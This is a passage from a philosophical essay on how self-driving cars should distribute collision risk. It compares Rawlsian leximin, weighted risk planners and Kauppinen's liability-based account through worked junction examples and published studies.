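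Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car that estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then performs the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, the car compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on, and it chooses at random only if all of them are equal. With this tie-breaking procedure, the rule is called leximin.

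In the worked example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car slows down without swerving, each pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance. Anyone who is not hit has a 99 per cent chance. The lowest chance of survival is 5 per cent if the car slows down and 1 per cent if it swerves, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians. On average about 3.8 people die, compared with about one if the car swerves. If the 5 and the 1 were swapped, the car would swerve. Three or four lives therefore depend on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any estimate a car could make in time.

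Leben replies that how odd this seems depends on how seriously one takes the veil of ignorance, and that any rule has some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is true, but it applies equally to rules that would save the four pedestrians.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, disputes Leben's derivation of the algorithm from Rawls. Rawls's maximin rule distributes primary goods, which are things such as liberty and income that people want whatever their other aims. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival is less obviously one. Leben has people behind the veil of ignorance choose between gambles, and Rawls did not design maximin to compare gambles over a good.

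Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a principle from the standard theory of rational choice. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble with a high enough chance of A and a small enough chance of C is better than B. People accept such gambles whenever they cross a road to buy something. Suppose a million people are subject to one of two policies. The first gives each of them a 5 per cent chance of survival. The second gives one of them a 4 per cent chance and all the others a 99 per cent chance. Leben's algorithm selects the first policy. Someone behind the veil who accepted the Archimedean property, and thought they were equally likely to be any of the million, would surely choose the second.

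Rawls would object to assuming that all positions are equally likely, because he thought people behind the veil of ignorance have no basis for assigning probabilities to their positions. This is more plausible for the basic structure of a society than for a crash, where everyone knows how many people are involved.

Leximin gives a quite different result when the outcomes are certain, as Keeling notes. If the car must kill either the passenger or all four pedestrians, the worst-off person dies either way, so the car compares what happens to the next-worst-off person. That person survives if the car hits the wall but dies if it hits the pedestrians, so the car protects the four. The pedestrians lose in Leben's example only because an impact is slightly less likely to kill each of them than to kill the passenger.

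Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, endorses this limited role for numbers. The number of people counts when the harms to individuals are equal, and otherwise the worst-off individual comes first. He could treat survival chances of 5 and 1 per cent as close enough to equal, which would save the pedestrians. But someone would then have to decide how close is close enough, the same difficulty that arises for Scanlon's tie-breaker and Broome's lotteries.

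Suppose that, in the junction case, hitting the barrier gave the passenger a 14 per cent risk instead of 12, with the other figures unchanged. Spinning would then have the lowest maximum risk, at 13 per cent, so Leben's car would spin. This would lower the passenger's risk by one percentage point but raise the pedestrian's and the cyclist's from 6 per cent to 13 each. Both could complain that they lost far more than the passenger gained. An ex ante contractualist who compares people's losses would agree, so one can consider each person's complaint separately and still reject the algorithm. A car that gave the highest risk a moderate weight, anywhere between 1.5 and 13, would hit the barrier in both versions of the case.

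Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, restrict the Rawlsian rule in another way. Their contractarian car minimises the largest expected harm as long as nobody else's expected harm passes a danger threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would not spin in the altered case, because spinning would put the pedestrian and the cyclist at 13 per cent. Before applying this rule, the car must exclude any action that breaks the traffic code or endangers road users who had no part in creating the dilemma. Who counts as involved can therefore matter more than the formula. If the cyclist counts as uninvolved, the car may not swerve, hit the barrier or spin, so the pedestrian bears the 24 per cent risk.

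Leben's algorithm also steers towards a motorcyclist in a helmet, since the helmet improves that rider's chances. Leben thinks it is misleading to say that the car targets or punishes the rider, because it is designed to protect whoever is worst off. He adds that if people behind the veil would choose leximin, the decisions it produces are fair by definition, but Keeling disputes that they would choose it. But the rider's complaint was about losing the benefit of the helmet to someone who could have worn one, and that complaint applies whatever the car is designed to do.

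### A planner that combines the measures

Leben recommended testing such principles in simulations with millions of interactions. He predicted that cars minimising total harm would have fewer collisions, while Rawlsian cars might have fewer fatal ones. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that uses several principles at once in both ordinary driving and emergencies, and published its code.

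The planner generates a large number of possible paths many times during a journey and estimates the risk that each path would impose on each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and calculates a penalty for each path in the highest level that contains any. It then follows the path with the lowest penalty.

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner derives the probability of a collision from the uncertainty in those predictions. The researchers defined harm as the probability of a serious injury given the change in a person's velocity. They estimated it from American crash records, with separate models for people in vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. The change in velocity depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the formula gives a change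 of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and about 0.5 for the car. The calculation does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics.

The first of the five principles, maximum acceptable risk, works as a threshold. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind the cyclist, and it may take a path above the threshold only when no better one exists. In that situation the planner also stops considering speed and comfort. Three of the other principles enter the cost of a path as follows:

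risk cost = *w*B × average risk + *w*E × average difference + *w*M × (greatest harm)^γ

The researchers' Bayes principle minimises the average risk, which is the total risk divided by the number of road users. Their equality principle uses the average difference in risk, which is the sum of the differences between pairs of road users divided by the number of pairs. The third term is their version of maximin. The fifth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

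For three people, weighting the first two terms equally is the same as setting *w* = 1 in the earlier formula, so the car would hit the barrier at the junction. But this is above the limit of 1/2, so the planner would also choose the manoeuvre that gave one person a 5 per cent risk without benefiting anyone, if the two manoeuvres were otherwise alike. The same problem arises with any number of road users because the formula uses averages. To prevent it, engineers would have to make the weight on equality no more than half the weight on average risk.

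The maximin term has a different weakness. Geisslinger and colleagues added it because a likely scratch and an unlikely death can have the same risk, and they wanted the planner to treat them differently. The term therefore measures the greatest possible harm "regardless of probability", which is different from both the highest individual risk in the table and Leben's lowest chance of survival. In the junction case, the greatest possible harm is death for all four manoeuvres, so the term is the same for each and does not affect the choice.

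In other cases the maximin term can have too much influence. If one path has a one in a million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another has a one in a thousand chance of one with a harm of 0.5, the second is more than five hundred times as risky, but the maximin term favours it. In ordinary driving the probabilities are tiny, so the risk terms are tiny too, while the harm term stays large. The researchers saw this difficulty and included the exponent γ, which is at least 1 and shrinks any harm below 1. But γ doesn't depend on the probability either. With equal weights and a second road user in no danger, it would have to be almost 70 for the planner to choose the safer path in this example. Replacing greatest harm with highest individual risk would solve the problem, but the planner would no longer treat severe harms as special.

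Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. They also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the hundred highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

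This is good evidence that a car can protect other people much better with little added risk to its passengers. It is weaker evidence for the particular principles. The ethical planner minimises the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge it, and in the simulated accidents, people outside the car suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this similarity partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents. They also didn't test a planner that minimised only total risk. Such a planner would probably also have treated pedestrians better than the selfish one did, so the comparison can't show what the equality and maximin terms added.

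### Whose estimate of the risk

All these measures require each person to have a single risk that the car can estimate. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the same encounter can carry different risks from different road users' perspectives. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because its own planned movements are part of the calculation. The other driver, who doesn't know the plan, may reasonably see a serious danger.

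Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective, and it does lack any estimate of what other drivers can predict. They also say that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems mistaken, since its harm formula uses both parties' masses and distinguishes pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles. They report that others have accused the planner of combining principles that can conflict, which is clearly true of total risk and equality, as the spin illustrates.

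The researchers' own planner has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the car's risk as the car estimates it, the altruistic setting minimises the risk to others as they would estimate it, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. The researchers tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios involving T-junctions, merging lanes and an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, to represent low, moderate and high uncertainty among other drivers about what the car would do.

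Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. In the collective setting, the car accelerated and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

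The collective setting, which Tolksdorf and colleagues describe as balancing everyone's risks, is mathematically a version of the total. It adds the car's risk in each possible collision to the other party's and divides by a number that is the same for every manoeuvre. Nothing in it stops the car from concentrating danger on one person when that lowers the total. At the junction, if everyone estimated the risks as the table does, the car would swerve towards the cyclist. Other road users did better in the simulations because the car's calculation now included their risks.

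The percentages also need some caution. They are reductions in calculated risk, which includes the uncertainty assumed for other drivers. The researchers set that uncertainty by hand, because models of what a human driver expects from a self-driving car are still rudimentary. As in Geisslinger and colleagues' simulations, the other road users did not react, so nobody could be startled into a crash.

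Whether that uncertainty should count depends on what it leads to. A driver who hasn't noticed the car in the blind spot may change lanes and hit it, which endangers both of them, and a good estimate from either perspective should include that danger. If the manoeuvre is safe whatever the driver does, the driver can still complain of being frightened, but this is a weaker complaint than having been endangered. Software that combines the two in a single figure could endanger one person to avoid frightening another.

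### How people share risk in ordinary traffic

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked members of the German public to share out risk. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everybody involved, and that driving closer to either neighbour made a collision with that neighbour more likely. Driving exactly in the middle made a collision least likely. Each person judged one of 29 situations, which varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, whether the neighbour on the right was a car or a cyclist, and whether the participant should imagine riding in the self-driving car.

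When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car held more people, they moved the self-driving car away from it, by about two steps for each additional person. Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although the difference was only marginally significant when there was one person on each side. Cyclists' greater vulnerability can't easily explain the extra room, because every collision was fatal.

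The middle position equalises the risks of people in the two neighbouring cars and minimises the highest individual risk. By moving away from it, participants accepted a higher risk for someone in the emptier car to protect more people in the fuller one. They were giving some weight to the total risk, whereas a strict egalitarian or a follower of Leben would have stayed in the middle. It is hard to infer more from an average of a few steps. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula, by comparison, contains no term for the number of people in a vehicle.

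Participants who imagined themselves in the self-driving car chose much the same positions as those who judged from outside, although moving off the middle made a collision more likely for them too. They apparently understood this, since 50 out of 57 people in a follow-up correctly identified the safest position for the passenger. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, in which people wanted a car that would protect them no matter what. People may be more generous when they face a small extra risk than when they face certain death. But the extra risk was imaginary, and 2,297 of the 4,104 people who began the survey failed the comprehension questions, so the remaining 1,807 may not represent the public very well.

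### Who may set the weights

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the car's designers currently decide most of the balance between conflicting aims. Krügel and Uhl don't want to leave it to manufacturers, and suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could stand in for a public consensus. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the weights to social consensus, but accept that countries, cultures or even individual users might want different ones.

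Letting users choose would be the hardest arrangement to defend. At the junction, the passenger has a 2 per cent risk if the car swerves and a 12 per cent risk if it hits the barrier. A passenger who could set *w* would have an incentive to keep it below 1/6, and the cyclist could rightly object that an interested party had set the weight. Manufacturers have a similar conflict of interest, because passengers are their customers and cyclists are not. A public authority that answers to all road users, and publishes the weights before any crash, is better placed to set them. Surveys can inform its choice, and Krügel and Uhl's result is some evidence that passengers would accept slightly more risk for the sake of others. The result cannot show that cyclists would do the same, because none of the participants imagined being the cyclist.

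Even a legitimate authority has to give the cyclist a reason for the number it chose. Suppose it set *w* at 0.1, so the car swerved and exposed the cyclist to an 18 per cent risk. The authority could explain that it accepts an extra point of total risk only if this removes at least ten points of difference, and that hitting the barrier would have removed only six. The cyclist could then ask why the rate was ten to one. Replying that most people preferred that rate fails for the same reasons as appealing to their preferences about age, and the cyclist has already found it inadequate to be told that the total is lower.

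A weight above 1/6 is easier to defend, because the authority can justify the result without mentioning the weight. If the car hits the barrier, the cyclist faces a 6 per cent risk and can point out that braking would have removed it. The authority can reply that braking would have exposed the pedestrian to a 24 per cent risk, a much larger burden. It can give the passenger, who faces a 12 per cent risk, the same kind of answer about each of the other manoeuvres. If the authority tests a proposed weight on many invented cases and can usually give such answers to whoever loses, it has a reason to adopt that weight. Where it can tell the loser only what the formula produced, it should change the formula.

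## Desert, liability and responsibility for the danger

If the car at the junction hits the barrier, the passenger may accept that every other manoeuvre would have put somebody in more danger, but still object that nobody would have been in danger if the pedestrian had looked before stepping out. Comparing the three people's risks leaves out how the danger arose. Goodall thinks this matters, and lists voluntariness and consent alongside vulnerability as factors that should affect a road user's exposure to risk.

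The passenger's answer could mean several things. A person is causally responsible for a danger if it would not have arisen without something they did. They are to blame for it if they acted badly in bringing it about. Desert is what a person merits, good or bad, because of their conduct or character. A person is morally liable to a harm if, through their own responsible action, they have lost the right not to bear it, so imposing it does not wrong them. Someone can be liable to a harm without deserving to suffer.

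In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) argues that liability should help to determine whom a car endangers. He accepts that when nobody is liable, a car should usually minimise harm, ignoring harms too minor to weigh against the serious ones. But when somebody is liable, he thinks the car may have to cause more total harm to avoid endangering someone who is not liable.

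### Two groups of runners

Kauppinen describes a case called Reckless, in which Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party. They pay no attention to traffic, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She can't brake in time. She has a wall on her left and a footpath on her right, where Sven is walking back to work. Ricky must risk either three lives or one, and Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong for her to steer towards Sven.

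In Lost Runners, Abe, Ben and Constantine are running the Stockholm marathon. They have excellent reason to believe that the route is closed to traffic, but misleading signs have sent them the wrong way. They jump over a barrier and land in front of Billy's car. Billy can't brake, and can avoid the three men only by steering towards Ned, who is walking back from lunch. This time Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer towards Ned.

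The physical events in the two cases are almost the same. In each, three men cause the danger by jumping into the road, and the driver can save them only by endangering one man who did nothing. So neither causal responsibility nor the number of lives can explain why the verdicts differ. Kauppinen argues that they differ because the men in Reckless could have foreseen the danger and the marathon runners could not. The table adds two more people to show how the other ideas differ. The careful driver comes from an example by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, and the murderer was made up for the table.

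| Person | Caused the danger? | To blame for it? | Liable to bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man racing home from a party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marathon runner whom signs misled | Yes | No | No |
| Careful driver whose car suddenly fails | Yes | No | To a low degree |
| Murderer who happens to be on the footpath | No | No | No |

Someone who believes in desert might say that the murderer deserves a terrible fate. That would not make him liable, because his crime has nothing to do with the runners or the truck. Kauppinen also denies that Tom, Dick and Harry deserve to be in danger of death, since they are just young men having fun. He claims only that Ricky would not violate their rights by leaving the danger with them.

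He supports this by considering self-protection. If Ricky steered towards Sven, Sven could permissibly use a shield to deflect the truck towards the three men, but the men could not permissibly redirect it towards him. Ned, by contrast, would have no right to deflect Billy's car towards the marathon runners. Some readers will think that Ned may save himself no matter whom the car would then hit, so this is weaker evidence than the verdicts about the drivers.

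### From self-defence to accidents

Kauppinen adapts McMahan's theory of when people may harm others in self-defence. McMahan was dissatisfied with Judith Thomson's earlier theory, which permits you to harm a person who would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even if that person is not responsible for the threat. This seems too harsh on a man who is about to land on you because somebody pushed him off a cliff, or on a man who turns on his bathroom light without knowing that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb.

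McMahan therefore holds that people are liable to defensive harm only if they are morally responsible for the threat. A person becomes liable by acting in a way that foreseeably endangers others when there is in fact sufficient reason not to. The man falling from the cliff did not act voluntarily, and the man at the light switch could not have known about the bomb, so neither is liable. Helen Frowe adds that people are not responsible for a threat if every alternative would have been unreasonably burdensome.

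The theory has one very controversial result, which concerns a driver who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. Freak circumstances send the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed, because he chose an activity he knew imposed risks. He later added that liability comes in degrees and the driver's is low. If the pedestrian could instead send the car into a tree, so that the driver lost a leg and she lost a finger, she should accept losing the finger. According to Kauppinen, a driver who was the only person able to get a heart attack patient to hospital would probably not be liable at all.

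McMahan's theory does not cover Reckless directly, because Tom, Dick and Harry are not threatening anybody. The truck is the threat to Sven, and the three men have only forced Ricky to choose. To extend the theory, Kauppinen uses an idea from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose but may be worse off because of their choices. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, the outcome of a deliberate gamble, from brute luck, which does not result from such a gamble. Tom, Dick and Harry have had bad option luck if the truck hits them, whereas Sven has had bad brute luck if it hits him, and has suffered because of somebody else's gamble.

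One could object that Sven gambled too, since vehicles sometimes leave the road. Kauppinen replies that a meteor could also hit your house, and that the distinction matters even though it is not always sharp. This reply is enough for the case of Sven and the truck, but it helps less at the junction, where the cyclist and the pedestrian both knew they were entering traffic.

### The conditions for liability

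Kauppinen turns these ideas into a test. A person is at least minimally responsible for a situation in which somebody must bear a risk if all of the following are true:

- The person was in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation.
- The person could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- The person acted voluntarily.

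The marathon runners fail the first condition. If Tom, Dick and Harry had been fleeing from a terrorist attack, they would have failed the second. Whether a risk is negligible depends on both how severe and how likely the harm is, so even a minute chance of a nuclear meltdown is not negligible.

Under the Responsibility Account of Liability to Accidental Harm, a person is liable in an unavoidable accident if and only if they are at least minimally responsible for the situation and the risk can be shifted to them. Under Required Risk-Shifting, anyone who can control the risk must move it from people who are not liable to people who are, ideally in proportion to their degree of liability, and must not move it the other way. Both duties are presumptive, so other considerations can override them. For instance, a parent might not have to steer towards their own reckless child.

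Kauppinen suggests that contractualists should accept these principles. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, how strongly a person can object to a policy depends partly on whether it gave them a fair chance to avoid the harm. Suppose officials move hazardous material through a town after warning everyone and giving them a real chance to stay away. Someone who ignores the warning and gets hurt may have no complaint. Similarly, Tom, Dick and Harry could easily have avoided the danger by walking home, so their objection to a policy that endangers them is much weaker than Sven's objection to one that endangers him.

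This is a good argument for taking responsibility into account, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kauppinen draws. A complaint weakened by responsibility for the danger can still outweigh another if much more is at stake. Suppose a man carelessly steps in front of a car and faces a 90 per cent risk of death unless it swerves, which would expose a pedestrian on the pavement to a 2 per cent risk. Even if carelessness halves the weight of the man's complaint, it remains more than twenty times as strong as the pedestrian's. Required Risk-Shifting still presumptively forbids the swerve, because swerving moves risk from a liable person to one who is not liable. Kauppinen could say that the difference in risk overrides the presumption, but then somebody has to decide how large a difference is enough.

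### Whether the car should endanger its own user

Most of the people a car might endanger would have to be observed closely before anyone could tell whether they were liable. Kauppinen thinks the car's user is an exception, because the user's choice to travel by car is already known. He imagines Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car well maintained and up to date. Freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine, and each option carries a high risk of a fatal or similarly grave injury to one of them. Kauppinen argues as follows:

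1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that they should know may put a non-liable person at risk of serious harm, assuming that the alternatives were not unreasonably costly.
2. Anyone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So even a careful user is liable to harm, to a low degree, if the foreseeable risk materialises.
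4. A person sunbathing in a recreational area is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If a third party can direct an unavoidable risk to either a liable or a non-liable person, and no other moral considerations interfere, the third party must direct it to the liable person.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party in relation to the user and the sunbather.
7. So the programmer must ensure that the car directs the risk, or a larger share of it, to the user by default.

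The second step follows from the account of liability and the fifth from Required Risk-Shifting, so anyone who accepts those principles but rejects the conclusion has to dispute the first, fourth or sixth step.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin provide the main reply to the first step. They object to blaming a crash on whoever was using the car at the time, because this person did nothing different from any other user and was "simply unlucky". If self-driving cars are safer, the user also did better than people who drive ordinary ones. Kauppinen answers that bad luck can excuse people from blame without removing their liability. Jerry has nothing to reproach himself for, but unlike Janey, he made a choice that foreseeably led to somebody having to bear a serious risk.

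The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin grant that some sort of liability "can always be morally justified" when people use dangerous vehicles. They conclude that all users should jointly pay for the damage their cars do, through a tax or compulsory insurance, but they reject making the unlucky user answer for the whole crash alone. They are also discussing who should answer for an accident after it has happened, and Jerry and other users can share the bill for a crash even though they cannot share the physical impact.

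A crash policy can still spread the burden in advance. If a million people used such cars and ten crashes like Jerry's happened each year, a policy of steering into the ravine would give each user a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of being the one in danger. Each user's small risk resembles an insurance premium. Spreading the risk this way answers the objection that Jerry was singled out, because every user accepted the same chance, at least if they all use their cars about equally.

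A harder problem is that the first step doesn't apply to everybody in a self-driving car. Someone who cannot drive and has no other way to reach a hospital may have no reasonable alternative, and a child in the back seat did not choose the journey. Neither is liable under Kauppinen's own conditions. The car will usually have no information about why its passengers are travelling, so a default against them will sometimes endanger people as innocent as Janey. The default still seems right in her case, because many users are liable to some degree and sunbathers are not.

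The fourth step is secure for a sunbather but less so for a cyclist, who also takes part in traffic and knows that crashes happen. Kauppinen asks whether Janey's counterpart in a similar case helped to create the danger by being there, and answers that the risk of a sunbather forcing such a choice is negligible, unlike the risk of moving a fairly large machine at speed near unprotected people. The risk from riding a bicycle falls between these two, much closer to the sunbather's.

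**Whose agent the programmer is.** The sixth step matters because Kauppinen thinks a driver might be allowed to protect her own life in a situation where a programmer may not protect the user's. Sherry, a careful driver whose car is heading for a sunbather, can save him only by steering into a ravine. Many philosophers believe people may give their own lives some priority, so Sherry may not have to sacrifice herself even if she is liable. A stranger controlling the car remotely would have no such excuse and would have to endanger Sherry. Kauppinen thinks the programmer is in the same position as the stranger, with no special obligation to the user.

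Manufacturers could dispute this on the grounds that passengers expect the car to act on their behalf. If that makes the programmer the user's agent, she might inherit his permission to protect himself, but no broader permission than he has. Kauppinen thinks Sherry might be allowed to let her car carry on towards the sunbather, but not to steer towards somebody to avoid the ravine. So even as the user's agent, the programmer would not be allowed to program the car to swerve into an innocent person to save him.

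Kauppinen's best reply makes the programmer's loyalties less important. Sherry might be excused because it is too much to ask a person to accept almost certain death to save a stranger. But when Jerry buys or enters his car, he has to accept only a minute chance of dying under a policy that protects Janey. That is not too much to ask, so he has no permission to protect himself that he could pass on to an agent. He can also decline the ride, while Janey has no choice about sharing a city with his car. If a public authority sets the policy, the sixth step is true regardless, because the authority has the same duties to both of them.

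Since Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen thinks that Janey should ideally share some of the burden. He suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering her. He doesn't derive these figures, and Janey could object to them. She is not liable at all, so any risk to her needs some other justification, such as the thought that Jerry is barely more responsible than she is.

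### The junction case again

Suppose first that the pedestrian in the junction case is responsible for the danger, having recklessly run out against a red light while looking at a phone. The pedestrian is liable, the cyclist is not, and the passenger is liable only to the low degree that applies to any user. Kauppinen's principles favour braking, which leaves the pedestrian with a 24 per cent risk, the passenger with 1 per cent and the cyclist with none.

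Now suppose that a faulty signal told the pedestrian to cross. The pedestrian is then in the same position as the marathon runners, and only the passenger has any liability. Hitting the barrier gives the passenger a 12 per cent risk and the other two people 6 per cent each. Spinning would raise the passenger's risk slightly, to 13 per cent, but would more than double the risk to the other two, who are not liable. So hitting the barrier is the best way to direct the danger towards the passenger.

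| Policy | If the pedestrian was reckless | If a faulty signal misled the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total risk | Swerve | Swerve |
| Minimise the highest risk | Hit the barrier | Hit the barrier |
| Put the passenger first | Brake | Brake |
| Shift risk to whoever is liable | Brake | Hit the barrier |

A car designed always to put its passengers first would also brake, because braking gives them the lowest risk. If the pedestrian was reckless, nobody could tell from the car's behaviour whether it had followed that policy or one based on fault. The policies would differ only in the case of the faulty signal, where the pedestrian is not at fault but a car that put its passengers first would still brake. A company that defends braking by blaming careless pedestrians should therefore be able to show that its cars behave differently when the pedestrian is not at fault.

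### Whether a car can judge fault

Kauppinen doubts that cars can apply his principles to people outside the car. To distinguish the two groups of runners, a driver has to notice party clothes or race numbers and infer what the men believed. He says people make such judgements every day and tend to be pretty good at them. For example, a subway passenger resents a man who pushed her through inattention, but not one who lost his balance. Kauppinen thinks it is quite impossible for present or near-future cars to catch such subtle cues in real time.

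Geisslinger and colleagues use a simpler test in their planner. The software calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach at each moment. If a possible collision lies inside that area, the road user counts as not responsible for it. If the collision lies outside because the person would have to break a traffic rule to get there, the planner treats the person as responsible and gives less weight to their risk. In the part of the cost that measures total risk, each person's risk counts as

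(1 − *r*) × risk

where *r* is the person's degree of responsibility. The researchers never let *r* reach 1, because the car would then stop caring about that person's risk altogether. They leave the size of the discount to future research.

The size of the discount can determine which option the car chooses. A car that minimised the total risk at the junction would swerve, at a total of 20 per cent. If it discounted the pedestrian's risk by a fraction *r*, braking would count as 24 × (1 − *r*) + 1. This falls below 20 once *r* exceeds about 0.21, so the car would then brake, moving the danger from the cyclist to the pedestrian. A car that minimised the highest risk would need a discount of more than half before it braked instead of hitting the barrier.

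A test based on traffic rules also can't distinguish recklessness from an innocent mistake. The marathon runners broke the same rule as the men from the party. If a faulty signal showed a pedestrian a walk sign while the car's light was green, the software would probably classify the pedestrian as a rule-breaker. Children run into the road without understanding the danger, and people with dementia may not know where they are. They are not liable under Kauppinen's conditions, but they may look the same on camera as people who are being reckless.

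Engineers could scale the discount to the estimated probability that the pedestrian is reckless. If recklessness justified a discount of 30 per cent and the car estimated that probability at 60 per cent, it would apply a discount of 18 per cent. That discount would no longer be enough to make the car brake at the junction. But an innocent pedestrian would still lose 18 per cent of the weight of their claim because other people who step out are often careless. This would be hard to justify to that pedestrian, who has done nothing to weaken the claim.

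Even when a pedestrian is certainly jaywalking, death is far out of proportion to the offence, and a car that endangers people for it can look like a court sentencing them to death. Kauppinen's distinction between liability and desert partly answers this objection. If jaywalkers deserved to be hit, that would be a reason to hit them even when the car could stop in time, but liability gives no such reason. Liability matters only when somebody has to bear the danger, and then sparing the jaywalker a disproportionate burden means putting the same burden on someone who did nothing wrong.

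The rest of the objection concerns procedure. Courts hear the accused before reaching a verdict and can sometimes correct a mistaken one. A car would have to decide within a fraction of a second whether a person had lost a right, and that person might not survive to dispute the decision. This is a reason to use responsibility only to choose between fairly equal dangers, and to presume that people are not liable unless the evidence is very strong.

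A defender of the discount could also point to its effects on behaviour. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop, and think a responsibility principle could discourage this. Kauppinen mentions a similar argument, that a moral code that ignored responsibility would give people less reason to avoid creating dangers. The extra deterrent is probably slight, because anyone who runs in front of a moving car already risks death if it can't stop. Few people will be more careful because of a term in the car's software, and children and confused people will not be deterred at all.

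If cars can't judge fault reliably, Kauppinen sees two possible compromises. Society could accept some violations of innocent people's rights in exchange for fewer deaths overall, provided such cases are rare. Or human drivers could take control wherever collisions with people are likely, which would probably cause more accidents but spare some innocent people. He rejects the more extreme option of keeping self-driving cars off the roads until they can recognise liability almost as well as people do.

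A simpler way to protect people like Sven is to design cars that never mount the pavement. Such a car would not endanger him to save three reckless runners, and it would not need information about their state of mind. It would also hit the three marathon runners instead of Ned, which Kauppinen would think wrong. But it would make that mistake only when innocent people appeared in the road and somebody else was on the pavement, and everyone could know beforehand where they were safe.

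### What vehicle experts think

Some of the people who build and regulate these cars reason in a similar way. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing self-driving vehicles and three held positions in regulatory bodies. In the first of two invented cases, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the person inside or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or which side of the road they were on, to see what would change each expert's mind.

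Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, ten to obeying the rules of the road, and ten to who bore most responsibility or risk. In the boulder case, eight said that the person in the car had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. They held this view even when the interviewers put more people in the car. This is in effect Kauppinen's conclusion about Jerry and Janey. One expert applied the same reasoning to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them. This goes further than Kauppinen, who requires that the liable person acted voluntarily.

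The experts who emphasised rules gave different reasons. One would program a car to "strike the person that's doing something illegal", which treats breaking a rule as enough to shift the danger onto that person. Another worried about safety rather than fault, thinking that a car allowed to break rules in an emergency might cause something worse. A third expert called the idea of jaywalking unethical because it "strips people of their own public space". If the law reserves most of a street for cars, a person can break the law just by crossing it, and programming a car to assign responsibility by law assumes that the law divided the street fairly.

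Five experts considered the character of the people at risk. One would save a single delightful person rather than five serial killers, and another asked how valuable each person was to society. These judgements concern desert or social worth, not who created the danger. Only three experts insisted that the car must always protect its occupants.

These figures show the range of opinion but not how common each view is among experts. Milford and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, most participants worked in Western countries, and each received different follow-up questions. The researchers say they can't tell from the answers whether experts care more about numbers than about rules. Six of the 46 avoided answering even when the interviewers pressed them.

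The public may have similar sympathies. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, report that players of the Moral Machine tended to favour people who behaved lawfully and to favour pedestrians over the car's passengers. Milford and colleagues also read the German Ethics Commission's guidelines as assigning more risk to those who create risk in traffic, for example by crossing on a red light.

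### Why triage usually ignores desert

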